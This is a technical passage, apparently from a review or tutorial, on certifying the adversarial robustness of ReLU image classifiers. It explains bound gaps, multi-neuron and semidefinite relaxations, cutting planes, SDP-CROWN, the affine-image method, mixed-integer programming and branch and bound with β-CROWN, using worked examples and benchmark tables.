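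Most of the undecided images on the small network were robust. Liao and colleagues' verifier runs α,β-CROWN briefly, then treats a few selected ReLUs exactly and relaxes the rest. It reduced the share of undecided images from 50% to 13%, averaging 46 seconds per image. At least 37% of the images were therefore robust, but α,β-CROWN had failed to certify them with a much longer time limit.

Even the ranking of methods can change with the network. In their 2026 paper on affine-image propagation, Chiu and colleagues tested several verifiers against l2 perturbations, including on networks from the 2019 barrier experiment. The table compares the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, α-CROWN, and the paper's own method, which relates the neurons in a layer to each other and also splits the problem into cases.

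| Network | l2 radius | Lipschitz product | α-CROWN | Affine-image method | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained for a small Lipschitz constant | 0.3 | 77 | 0 | 82.5 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for a small Lipschitz constant | 8/255 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 70.5 | 72.5 |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.15 | 0 | 3 | 86.5 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 0 | 5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |

The crude Lipschitz product certifies far more images than α-CROWN on the first two networks, but none on the other two. On the ordinarily trained MNIST network, at least 86.5% of the images are robust at that radius, but α-CROWN alone certifies almost none of them.

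Maleki, Adibi and colleagues call one form of this problem misalignment between training and verification. Their MNIST network had been trained for one semidefinite bound, but they verified it with a linear method and a different semidefinite method. They give this mismatch as one reason the two methods certified different shares of the images. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness also varies with the random seed used in training, for networks checked with α,β-CROWN. Part of that variation may come from the networks' true robustness rather than from the bound.

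Tang shows mathematically how strongly the gap can depend on the weights. In a deep network whose weights are all positive and equal, the error from relaxing the first layer shrinks toward zero with depth if the weights into each neuron add up to less than 1. If they add up to more than 1 and the perturbations are large enough, the average error over random inputs grows without limit. But the network's outputs shrink or grow by the same factor as the error, so the size of a gap means little unless it is compared with the margins.

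### Finding out why inputs stay undecided

When verified accuracy is low, the undecided share is the first thing to check, because it is the most that a tighter bound could gain. Measuring it requires a strong attack, since a weak one leaves non-robust inputs among the undecided. Salman and colleagues measured an error of 11.5% under PGD for a PGD-trained network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. The integer solver found counterexamples that PGD had missed, which raised the error to 14.4%.

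For each undecided input, the next step is to record the certified lower bound and the smallest margin the attack found. The worst-case margin lies between them, so their difference is at least as large as the bound gap. If the difference is small, the bound is close to the worst-case margin, and that margin is near zero.

A histogram of the lower bounds shows roughly how many more inputs a tighter method might certify. In the ten-input example, intervals leave six inputs undecided, with lower bounds of −0.4, −0.8, −1.2, −1.5, −1.8 and −2.5. Raising every bound by 0.5 would certify one of them, and raising every bound by 1 would certify two. The input at −2.5 can never be certified, because its worst-case margin is −0.5. A good attack would find an adversarial example for it, which would remove it from the histogram. If nearly all the bounds lie far below zero, a slightly tighter method of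 the same kind is unlikely to help.

An average of the bounds can't replace the histogram. The average interval bound over the ten inputs is −0.12, although four of them are certified. Averaging over rival classes is just as misleading. Liao and colleagues list the bounds for one CIFAR-10 image against each of its nine rivals. Eight are positive, from 1.47 to 5.6, and the average is 3.16. The remaining bound is −0.639, so the image is undecided. Further effort on this image should go into that one rival, both to tighten its bound and to attack it directly. (Chiu and colleagues plot average margins against the radius and mark where each curve crosses zero, which is useful for comparing methods but doesn't give verified accuracy.)

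Counts of unstable neurons help to locate the looseness within the network. If none is unstable, the margin is linear over the perturbation set and backward substitution is exact. Otherwise, the count should give more weight to neurons that matter more. Tang proves that with parallel upper and lower lines, each unstable neuron adds at most

$$|a| \cdot \frac{-lu}{u - l}$$

to the gap, where a is the coefficient that the backward pass gives to the neuron's output, and l and u are the ends of its input range. In the example network, both hidden neurons have a coefficient of −1 and a range from −2 to 2, so each can add up to 1. The formula limits the gap to 2, and the actual gap is 1. Sorting neurons by this quantity shows which ones could be responsible for most of the loss.

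Some neurons appear unstable only because their computed ranges are too wide, like ReLU(h1 + h2 − 3.5) in the previous section. Running the network on many perturbed inputs, including those from the attack, gives a rough check. A neuron whose input takes both signs is certainly unstable. If a neuron's input never changes sign in these runs, the neuron may be stable, and a tighter range could remove the need to relax it.

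Salman and colleagues list three sources of looseness: treating the ranges within a layer as independent, passing errors in early ranges on to later layers, and relaxing each unstable ReLU. Changing one part of the verifier at a time can help separate them. Liao and colleagues did this on their smallest network by computing the third layer's ranges twice, first using second-layer ranges from a linear program and then using second-layer ranges from their partly exact method. The partly exact method made the third layer's ranges much tighter, so much of their looseness had come from the second layer.

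On small networks, an exact solver can measure the gap directly. *(DNN)²* (2026) does this for 100 ReLU networks and reports that its relaxation matches the exact answer in 95% of cases, while a standard semidefinite relaxation leaves significant gaps. On networks too large to solve exactly for every input, running the solver on a few undecided inputs with a long time limit can still show whether the bound is failing to certify robust ones.

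## Bounds that treat several neurons or inputs together

In the example network, no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can prove a margin bound above −0.5, although the worst-case margin is 0.5. Each triangle depends only on the sum entering its neuron, not on which inputs produced it. At x1 = 1, the triangles therefore allow h1 + h2 to reach 3, but its true maximum is 2.

A verifier can recover some of this lost dependence by relaxing a neuron over all its inputs, by constraining several neurons jointly, or by bounding products of neuron values with semidefinite programming. All three methods take more computation than linear bound propagation.

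### One neuron over all its inputs

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, bound each neuron in terms of its separate inputs instead of their sum. For h1 this gives two upper limits:

$$h_1 \le 1 + x_1, \qquad h_1 \le 1 + x_2$$

The second limit, h1 ≤ 1 + x2, holds whether the neuron is off or on. If it is off, h1 is 0, and 1 + x2 is never negative. If it is on, h1 equals x1 + x2, which is at most 1 + x2 because x1 is at most 1. The triangle's upper line, (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, is the average of the two limits, so it is never below the smaller of them. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, for example, the triangle allows h1 to reach 1, while the second limit caps it at 0, its true value.

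The same argument gives h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two limits makes x2 cancel:

$$h_1 + h_2 \le (1 + x_2) + (1 - x_2) = 2$$

The margin is therefore at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, which is exactly the worst case.

For a neuron whose inputs each have a known range, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derive every inequality needed to describe the smallest convex region that contains the neuron's graph. A neuron with two inputs needs at most two upper bounds on its output, but one with 100 inputs can need about 5 × 10³⁰. A verifier doesn't have to list them all, because it can find the one that a given point violates most in time proportional to the number of inputs.

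Their faster verifier, FastC2V, uses this search to improve linear bound propagation. It runs a backward pass with the usual lines, finds an input at which the resulting bound is lowest, and runs forward from there to see what values the lines allow. Wherever one of the new inequalities rules out a neuron's value, it replaces that neuron's upper line and then repeats the backward pass. In the example, the first pass gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2, which is largest wherever x1 = 1. Suppose the verifier picks x2 = 0. Both lines then allow 1.5, but the new limits allow only 1, so it replaces both lines and the next pass gives the exact bound. (If it had picked x2 = 1, it would have replaced only the line for h2 and needed another round.)

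A slower verifier, OptC2V, starts from the linear program (LP) with all the triangles. In each of three rounds, it adds the most violated inequality for each neuron and solves the program again. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method certified under l-infinity perturbations. The kPoly column comes from an earlier paper on a method that constrains groups of neurons, and the last column counts the images that an attack failed to break.

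| Network | Radius | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle LP | OptC2V | kPoly | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6x100, fully connected | 0.026 | 160 | 279 | 201 | 429 | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST 9x200, fully connected | 0.015 | 259 | 392 | 307 | 528 | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.12 | 162 | 274 | 242 | 436 | 347 | 746 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, trained to be easy to certify | 0.3 | 652 | 691 | 743 | 771 | 736 | 831 |
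| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, PGD-trained | 2/255 | 359 | 390 | 373 | 398 | 399 | 482 |

The triangle LP solves for the range of every hidden neuron, so it is as tight as a relaxation that treats each ReLU separately can be. FastC2V certifies more images than the LP on four of these five networks, and in much less time. On the 9x200 network, FastC2V took 57 seconds per image and the LP took 47 minutes. OptC2V took 58 minutes per image on that network and certified 221 more images than the LP. On the 6x100 network, even kPoly certified only about half of the images on which the attack failed.

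These limits are the tightest possible for one neuron whose inputs can vary independently. Inputs do vary independently in the first hidden layer under l-infinity perturbations, where they are pixels. In deeper layers the inputs are other hidden neurons, whose values depend on each other, so the limits are somewhat loose.

### Constraints on groups of neurons

An inequality can also tie two neurons together:

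$$h_1 + h_2 \le x_1 + 1$$

The difference h1 + h2 − x1 equals −x1 if both neurons are off, x2 if only h1 is on, −x2 if only h2 is on, and x1 if both are on. None of these values can exceed 1, so h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1. Since x1 is at most 1, h1 + h2 is at most 2, and the margin bound is again exactly 0.5.

The joint constraint is tighter than the separate limits at other inputs. At x1 = x2 = 0, the separate limits allow both neurons to be 1, while the joint constraint limits their sum to 1. In general, the joint constraint is h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1, compared with h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2 from the triangles.

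This improvement depends on information about which pairs of sums can enter the two neurons. If the verifier used only the range of each sum, −2 to 2, it would have to allow both sums to be 2. Then h1 + h2 would be 4, and even the triangles could not give a limit below 4. Group methods therefore need constraints that relate the neurons' inputs to each other, as well as the range of each input.

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues introduced joint relaxations of several neurons in 2019 with kPoly, which is designed to find the smallest convex region containing the inputs and outputs of up to k unstable neurons in a layer at a time. PRIMA, from 2022, approximates these regions so that larger problems can be handled.

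Including only unstable neurons can lose information. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows this with a small network that computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). The network has only one unstable neuron, so grouping unstable neurons gives the ordinary triangle relaxation and an upper bound of 1.5 on the output. If the relaxation also includes the stable neuron that carries x2, it yields ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, and the upper bound falls to 1, the exact maximum.

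The number of joint constraints grows quickly with the size of a group. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* considers sums in which each neuron has coefficient −1, 0 or 1 and at least two coefficients are nonzero. There are 4 such sums for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. The method therefore picks only two or three neurons from one layer, using a score adapted from rules for choosing which neuron to split. It finds the constant of each inequality much as in the check above, by bounding every on/off combination separately and keeping the loosest result.

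Shmuel and Katz added their method to the Marabou verifier and ran 344 robustness queries on small MNIST networks, with a limit of almost four hours each. Marabou alone settled 202 queries, with either a proof or a counterexample. With joint constraints on the selected neurons it settled 301, but with joint constraints on nearly all neurons it settled only 94, because computing the constraints took too long. Constraining nearly all neurons did better only on a network with multiplication and softmax, where it settled all 36 queries, while constraining the selected neurons settled 29.

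### Cutting planes

Optimisation researchers call an inequality like h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 a cutting plane, because every real behaviour of the network satisfies it but it cuts off part of the relaxation. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) presents GCP-CROWN, which can use any such inequality without an LP solver. It adds a multiple of the inequality to the margin. With a multiplier β of at least 0, the example becomes

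$$2.5 - h_1 - h_2 + \beta\,(h_1 + h_2 - x_1 - 1)$$

The added term is never positive in the real network, so a lower bound on this expression is also a lower bound on the margin. At β = 0 the bound is the usual −0.5. At β = 1 the hidden neurons cancel and leave 1.5 − x1, which is at least 0.5. The bound rises steadily with β between these values, so gradient ascent can find a good multiplier the same way α-CROWN finds slopes.

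Finding useful cuts is the harder task. GCP-CROWN takes them from a general-purpose integer solver, which doesn't exploit the structure of neural networks and becomes slow on large ones. BICCOS, from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), derives cuts from cases that the verifier has already proved safe while splitting the problem. If a combination of on and off neurons can't contain a counterexample, a cut can exclude that combination from all the remaining cases. This let BICCOS handle benchmarks that were too large for earlier cutting-plane methods.

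In the l2 tests that Chiu and colleagues ran on nine networks for their 2025 paper on SDP-CROWN, adding cuts with GCP-CROWN or BICCOS never raised verified accuracy by more than five percentage points over β-CROWN, which extends α-CROWN with splitting but adds no cuts. This isn't a fair test of cuts in general, because GCP-CROWN can't generate proper cuts for l2 perturbations, according to the same group's 2026 paper.

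### Why no convex relaxation is always exact

With one hidden layer, a relaxation that treats all the neurons jointly can always be exact, because the margin is linear in the hidden neurons' outputs and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex region containing it. Computing that region is hard in general, since verification is NP-hard even for one hidden layer.

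With more layers, even unlimited computation per layer isn't enough. Mao and colleagues give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1 and two neurons in the first hidden layer, u1 and u2. They can equal (2, 0) or (0, 2), but u1 and u2 can't both be 1. The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is at least 1 for all values the neurons can take.

Any convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output would be 0. A verifier that relaxes one layer at a time can't remove this point later, so its lower bound is at most 0. Multiplying the last layer's weights by a large enough constant makes the gap as large as one likes, but it multiplies the true output too. Mao and colleagues prove that the gap can also be arbitrarily large relative to the output.

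Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the problem either. If each group contains a fixed fraction of the layers, below 100%, one can add identity layers, which copy their inputs, between the two halves of such a network until no group spans both. The result holds for sigmoid and tanh as well as ReLU, and a proof checker has verified the proofs.

Joint relaxations can still give exact bounds for some functions where triangles can't. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) showed that triangles never give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs. Mao and colleagues prove that every continuous function made of linear pieces can be computed by some ReLU network that the best layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. Their construction builds the exact bounds into the network, so it doesn't help find them, but it suggests that training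 might produce networks suited to joint relaxations.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite programming (SDP) captures dependence through products of neuron values. A ReLU's output h is max(0, z) exactly when h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. In the example, the last condition gives

$$h_1^2 = h_1(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2^2 = h_2(x_1 - x_2)$$

Adding these equations and rearranging gives

$$(h_1 + h_2 - x_1)^2 + (h_1 - h_2 - x_2)^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2$$

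Under the l-infinity perturbation, the right side is at most 2, so h1 + h2 − x1 is at most √2. Then h1 + h2 is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and the margin is at least about 0.09. This certifies the input, although the bound is lower than the exact 0.5 that the other two approaches give.

An SDP solver searches for the best argument of this kind automatically. It uses a matrix with one entry for the product of every pair of inputs and neurons, so each ReLU condition becomes a linear constraint on the entries. When the entries are products of actual values, the square of any weighted sum of those values is non-negative. The relaxation allows every matrix with this property, including some that no actual values could produce. In the example, its best bound is the 0.09 above.

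Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proposed this semidefinite relaxation in 2018. Its main drawback is the size of the matrix. Chiu and Zhang (2023), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, give the example of an MNIST classifier with only 200 ReLUs, which needs a 986 by 986 matrix. That is almost a million entries, already near the limit of standard solvers.

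Their method replaces the matrix with a much narrower one, which has at most ten columns in their experiments. The smaller problem is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a suboptimal solution. They therefore use duality to compute a lower bound from the multipliers that the solver also returns, instead of relying on the solution directly. This bound is valid for any multipliers, and good ones make it tight.

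Chiu and Zhang tested the low-rank method on MNIST networks from the convex barrier experiment, but under l2 perturbations. On the first 1,000 images that the PGD-trained network classified correctly, at radius 1.0, CROWN certified 45, the best triangle LP 209, and α,β-CROWN 672 with a limit of 300 seconds. The low-rank method certified 762, averaging 47 seconds each, and at most 774 could be robust. For the ordinarily trained network at radius 0.7, it certified 381 images and α,β-CROWN certified 124, where at most 485 could be robust. However, these networks have only two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and the low-rank method's running time still grows roughly with the cube of the network's size.

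### SDP-CROWN and the shape of an l2 ball

SDP-CROWN brings part of this tightness to larger networks by changing only one number in each layer's linear bound. It targets l2 perturbations, for which α-CROWN is especially loose. α-CROWN's linear bounds have to hold over a box that encloses the l2 ball, and in n dimensions the box's corners are √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface.

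Suppose x1 and x2 in the example can move by an l2 distance of up to 1. The inputs to the two neurons, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, then fill a disc of radius √2. The box around this disc also allows z1 = z2 = √2, which would require x1 = √2, above its maximum of 1. α-CROWN bounds each neuron with lines that hold over the whole box, which gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + √2 and a margin bound of 0.09. The true worst-case margin is still 0.5.

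SDP-CROWN keeps α-CROWN's slopes but requires the bound to hold only over the ball. Let g be the row of slopes, and let g⁻ be the same row with its positive entries set to 0. For neuron inputs in a ball of radius ρ around zero, the constants in the two methods' lower bounds are

$$-\rho\,\lVert g^- \rVert_1 \quad (\alpha\text{-CROWN}), \qquad -\rho\,\lVert g^- \rVert_2 \quad (\text{SDP-CROWN})$$

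In the example, both slopes are −½ and ρ is √2. Replacing α-CROWN's constant of −√2 with SDP-CROWN's −1 raises the margin bound from 0.09 to the exact value, 0.5. If x3 were 2.2 instead of 2.5, SDP-CROWN would certify the input but α-CROWN would not.

For a layer of n neurons, the constant can improve by a factor of up to √n. Chiu and colleagues prove that no better constant exists for these slopes in a single layer with inputs centred at zero. For other centres, SDP-CROWN chooses one extra parameter per layer by gradient ascent, while a full SDP has about n² parameters per layer.

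The CIFAR-10 network with a small Lipschitz constant from the previous section has about 65,000 neurons. SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of 200 images on this network, 61 percentage points more than α-CROWN but only 16 more than the Lipschitz product. SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image, while the Lipschitz product took about a second in total. Chiu and colleagues retrained all the test networks in the 2025 paper to have small Lipschitz constants.

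SDP-CROWN's bounds are also looser than the full relaxation's. On the smallest MNIST network, SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% of the images in 2.5 seconds each, while the low-rank SDP method certified 53% in about 18 minutes each. The 53% figure is hard to reconcile with the 2026 paper, which reports that at most 50.5% of images survive an attack on what appears to be the same network at the same radius. A sound verifier can't certify an image that an attack breaks, so either the test images differ or one of the results is wrong.

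### Geometric and functional loss

In their 2026 paper on the affine-image method, Chiu and colleagues separate the looseness of a layer's bound into two parts. Geometric loss comes from enclosing the possible inputs to the layer's neurons in a larger, simpler set. Functional loss comes from using a linear bound that isn't the best one for that set.

α-CROWN has only geometric loss, because its best bound is exact for the box, but the box can be much too large. This happens under l-infinity perturbations too. In the original example, the possible pairs of z1 and z2 form a diamond that fills only half of the box around it, and this accounts for the entire bound gap of 1.

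SDP-CROWN reduces the geometric loss by intersecting the box with an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the individual neurons. This works poorly if the neurons are strongly correlated. For example, when two neurons compute nearly the same sum, their possible inputs form a thin diagonal ellipse. An axis-aligned ellipse must be wide in every direction to contain it, so it also includes points where the two sums differ greatly. SDP-CROWN also has functional loss because it takes its slopes from α-CROWN, and those slopes may not suit this smaller intersection.

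The affine-image method keeps the tilted ellipsoid by representing it as the previous layer's set transformed by the layer's weights. For an l2 perturbation, this representation is exact in the first layer. In later layers, any error in the previous set carries over. The method also optimises the slopes freely, which reduces the functional loss.

Using the tilted set requires a large matrix to be positive semidefinite, which takes a lot of computation to enforce directly. The method instead uses a stricter condition that is much easier to check. After a rescaling that the verifier can optimise, each diagonal entry must be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Any symmetric matrix that meets this condition is positive semidefinite. In convolutional layers most of the entries are zero, so the check is fast on a GPU.

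### Comparing the methods under l2 perturbations

The 2026 paper tests these methods on 14 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Nine come from the SDP-CROWN paper and were trained to have small Lipschitz constants; the other five were not. The table gives verified accuracy in per cent for three of the networks, and the average time per image for the first. β-CROWN, BICCOS and the last version of the affine-image method also split the problem into cases, with a limit of 150 seconds per image.

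| Method | CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, radius 32/255 | Time | MNIST CNN-small ADV, radius 0.25 | MNIST ConvLarge, radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz product | 0 | 0.4 s | 0 | 77 |
| α-CROWN | 0.5 | 2.5 s | 0 | 0 |
| SDP-CROWN | 9 | 8 s | 33 | 79.5 |
| β-CROWN | 12.5 | 122 s | 2.5 | 0 |
| BICCOS | 13.5 | 123 s | 3.5 | 0 |
| Affine-image | 39.5 | 25 s | 90.5 | 82.5 |
| Affine-image with splitting | 49 | 49 s | 96.5 | 82.5 |
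| At most (PGD attack) | 63.5 | | 98.5 | 84 |

On CNN-A-Adv, an adversarially trained network, the affine-image method without splitting certifies about three times as many images as BICCOS in a fifth of the time. Splitting increases the share of images certified by almost ten percentage points, but up to 14.5% of the images may still be robust and uncertified. On the MNIST network CNN-small ADV, nearly all the images are robust, but every older method fails to certify most of them.

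ConvLarge is designed to have a small Lipschitz constant. The product of its layers' constants is 1.21, compared with 632 for CNN-A-Adv. Certifying with this product therefore comes close to the limit, while β-CROWN and BICCOS, like α-CROWN, certify no images. The affine-image method improves only slightly on SDP-CROWN here, because the ball that SDP-CROWN propagates through the network is already nearly tight.

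SDP-CROWN certifies far more images than BICCOS on both MNIST networks but fewer on CNN-A-Adv, so the ranking depends on the network. The 2026 paper extends the theory to other norms, including l-infinity, but all its experiments use l2, the norm for which α-CROWN's boxes fit worst. Its results therefore don't show how much the affine-image method would gain over α-CROWN under the more common l-infinity perturbations.

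Chiu and colleagues switched on the parts of the method one at a time and measured the average margin bounds. On the networks without Lipschitz training, optimising the slopes tightened SDP-CROWN's bounds, keeping the tilted ellipsoid tightened them further, and optimising the rescaling gave the tightest bounds. On the networks with small Lipschitz constants, the variants gave almost the same bounds. Both kinds of loss therefore matter in practice, but mainly on networks not trained to suit these bounds.

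The paper reports no error bars. Its percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 test images per network, as in the 2025 paper. With that sample size, the large differences on CNN-A-Adv are unlikely to be due to chance, but a one-point difference is only two images. The method currently supports only ReLU networks. The radii are also small. On CIFAR-10, an l2 certificate at 32/255 covers an l-infinity radius of only about 0.6/255.

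## Splitting the problem until the bound decides

A verifier can split the problem into two cases, one with an unstable ReLU off and one with it on, which removes the looseness that neuron causes. If it proves both cases safe, the original problem is safe too. Repeating this for enough neurons always gives an exact answer, but every extra neuron can double the number of cases.

### Branch and bound on the example network

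Branch and bound starts by bounding the margin with a fast relaxation. If the bound isn't positive, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into a case where the neuron is off and a case where it is on. It bounds each case, drops those with a positive bound and splits the others again. The search ends when no cases are left or when it finds a counterexample.

In the example network the margin is 2.5 − h1 − h2, and linear bounds on both neurons give a lower bound of −0.5. The verifier can tighten this by splitting on h1. In the "off" case h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5. In the "on" case h1 equals x1 + x2, and the verifier still bounds h2 by its upper line, (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. The margin is then at least 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, which falls to −0.5 at x1 = x2 = 1, so this case requires a second split, on h2.

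| h1 | h2 | Lower bound on the margin | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| relaxed | relaxed | −0.5 | Split on h1 |
| off | relaxed | 0.5 | Certified |
| on | relaxed | −0.5 | Split on h2 |
| on | off | 0.5 | Certified |
| on | on | 0.5 | Certified |

The three certified cases cover every allowed input, and their lowest bound, 0.5, equals the worst-case margin. Checking every combination of the two neurons took four cases earlier. Branch and bound needs only three because it does not have to split h2 when h1 is off.

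The first split alone does not improve the overall bound, which is the lowest bound among the cases and is still −0.5. Progress in a real search can be just as uneven.

Of the ten inputs that differ only in x3, linear bounds certified six. Splitting certifies the other three robust inputs, so verified accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, which is the true robust accuracy. For the remaining input, with x3 = 1.5, the margin is 1.5 − 2·x1 when both neurons are on. This equals −0.5 at x1 = 1, and that case uses no relaxation, so the verifier has found a real counterexample.

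### Mixed-integer programming

A general-purpose solver can do the splitting if the on/off choice is written as a variable. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable ReLU a switch a, which is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. For a neuron with input z between l and u, and output h, the constraints are

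$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge z, \quad h \le u\,a, \quad h \le z - l(1 - a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

When a = 0, the third constraint forces h down to 0. When a = 1, the fourth keeps h from exceeding z and the second keeps it from falling below z, so h equals z. Everything else in the network is linear, so minimising the margin becomes a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

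The solver first lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1. For h1 in the example, the two upper limits are then 2a and z + 2 − 2a. The output can't exceed their average, z/2 + 1, which is the upper line of the triangle relaxation. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, setting both switches to 0.75 lets both neurons reach 1.5, and the margin is again −0.5. The solver then fixes one switch at 0 or 1 and solves the program again, so it is doing branch and bound with the triangle relaxation.

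Tjeng and colleagues were the first to find the exact robust accuracy of MNIST classifiers under l-infinity perturbations. The table shows four networks with the same small convolutional design, each trained for the radius at which it was tested. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Radius | Clean | Best earlier verified accuracy | True robust accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11 | 94.18 | 95.62 | 95.89 |
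| 0.2 | 95.77 | 82.50 | 89.32 | 90.46 |
| 0.3 | 88.60 | 64.97 | 74.21 | 77.30 |
| 0.4 | 73.87 | 37.51 | 51.02 | 60.78 |

At radius 0.4, 13.5% of the images were robust but the earlier bound failed to certify them, and almost 10% had counterexamples that PGD missed. The solver averaged less than eight seconds per image on each of these networks.

These networks had been trained to be easy to certify. Another network of the same design, trained with PGD attacks, took 136 seconds per image at radius 0.1, compared with 3.5 seconds for the one in the table. The solver hit its limit of 1,200 seconds on 3% of the images, so the network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 92.79% to 95.79%.

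Both networks have 4,804 ReLUs, but an average of 546 were unstable in the PGD-trained network and 121 in the other. Tjeng and colleagues also drop a rival class before the search if its highest possible logit is below another class's lowest. This removed an average of only 3.1 of the nine rivals for the PGD-trained network and 6.6 for the other. A network with 48,064 ReLUs, 312 of them unstable, took 46 seconds per image. One with 500 ReLUs, 298 of them unstable, took 312 seconds, and no rivals could be ruled out for it in advance.

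### How tighter bounds shrink the search

With 121 unstable neurons, there are about 3 × 10³⁶ on/off combinations. Yet on the easy network at radius 0.1, the solver examined an average of 1.91 cases per image and decided at least half of the images without any search. It could skip nearly all the combinations because a positive bound on one case also settles every case split from it.

A tighter starting bound can make the search much smaller. Suppose, as a simplification, that each split raises the bound by 0.1 in both halves. A bound that starts at −0.95 needs ten rounds of splitting to get above zero, and the search ends with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. A bound that starts at −0.45 needs five rounds and ends with 32 cases, so raising the starting bound by 0.5 reduces the number of cases by a factor of 32. By the same reasoning, inputs that are only just robust take the most computation to certify,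 because their cases need almost exact bounds.

Tighter ranges for the hidden neurons raise the bounds and leave fewer unstable neurons to split. Tjeng and colleagues measured this effect by deliberately loosening the ranges. When they computed each neuron's range over all possible images instead of only those in the perturbation set, the average number of cases rose from 1.91 to 650, and the search time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds. When they made each range symmetric, so that −0.1 to 2 became −2 to 2, the search averaged 1,279 cases and 133 seconds, and it timed out on 3% of the images.

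Computing tight ranges takes time too. Tjeng and colleagues start with intervals and solve linear programs only for neurons that the intervals leave unstable, since a tighter range for a stable ReLU would change nothing. This cut the time spent on ranges from 7.7 to 3.4 seconds per image without lengthening the search.

### β-CROWN and the split constraints

Linear programs are slow to solve in large numbers and hard to run on a GPU. Linear bound propagation suits GPUs, but in its original form it cannot use the condition that a split imposes. When a split fixes a neuron as on, the neuron's input z must be at least 0, so the verifier should ignore every network input that makes z negative.

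The example above didn't need this condition, because its worst points already satisfied it. The condition matters for the earlier margin ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.2, whose worst case is 0.2 for x between −1 and 1. In the "on" case the margin becomes 0.5x + 0.2, and a verifier that omits the condition x ≥ 0 gets −0.3 at x = −1. In the "off" case the margin is −0.5x + 0.2, and omitting x ≤ 0 also gives −0.3, at x = 1. There are no neurons left to split, so the verifier can never certify the input.

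Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, add the condition to the margin with a multiplier β of at least 0, as GCP-CROWN does with cutting planes. In the "on" case the expression to minimise becomes

$$0.5x + 0.2 - \beta x$$

The verifier can now let x range over the whole interval from −1 to 1, which gives the bound 0.2 − |0.5 − β|. This equals the useless −0.3 at β = 0 and the exact value, 0.2, at β = 0.5. The "off" case works the same way with +βx.

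In a deep network, every split neuron gets its own multiplier β, which enters the backward pass at that neuron's layer. Gradient ascent adjusts these multipliers together with the slopes α, which gives the verifier α,β-CROWN its name. For fixed ranges of the hidden neurons, the best multipliers and slopes give the same bound as a linear program that includes the split conditions. Like α-CROWN, β-CROWN can also tighten those ranges.

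The multipliers also let the verifier detect impossible cases. Suppose it has switched ReLU(x − 0.5) on and ReLU(x) off. No x satisfies both conditions. If both constraints have the same multiplier β, the added terms are −β(x − 0.5) + βx = 0.5β. The bound rises without limit as β grows, and the verifier discards the case as soon as the bound is positive. Without the multipliers, it might keep splitting a case that contains no inputs.

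Wang and colleagues report that branch and bound was up to a thousand times faster with β-CROWN than with linear programs. Stopping the search early still gives a valid result, because the lowest bound among the remaining cases holds for the whole problem. When stopped early, β-CROWN reached higher verified accuracy than a semidefinite method in about a thousandth of the time. For l2 perturbations, however, Chiu and Zhang's low-rank semidefinite method did better than α,β-CROWN on two small networks.

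### Choosing which neuron to split

Splitting a poorly chosen neuron early in the search wastes time because the verifier repeats the same work in both halves. BaBSR, a widely used rule, uses the existing bounds to estimate how much the bound would rise if each neuron were split, and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, computes the bounds of both halves for each, and picks the one with the largest improvement.

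Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, test two levels of splits before choosing one. In α,β-CROWN they do this for 15 candidates in each of the first five rounds and then return to FSB. Their scores favour splits that help both halves, because the verifier has to prove both. One version computes ab/(a + b + 1), where a and b are the numbers of other neurons that become stable in each half. A split that stabilises five neurons in each half scores 2.3, while one that stabilises nine in one half and one in the other scores 0.8.

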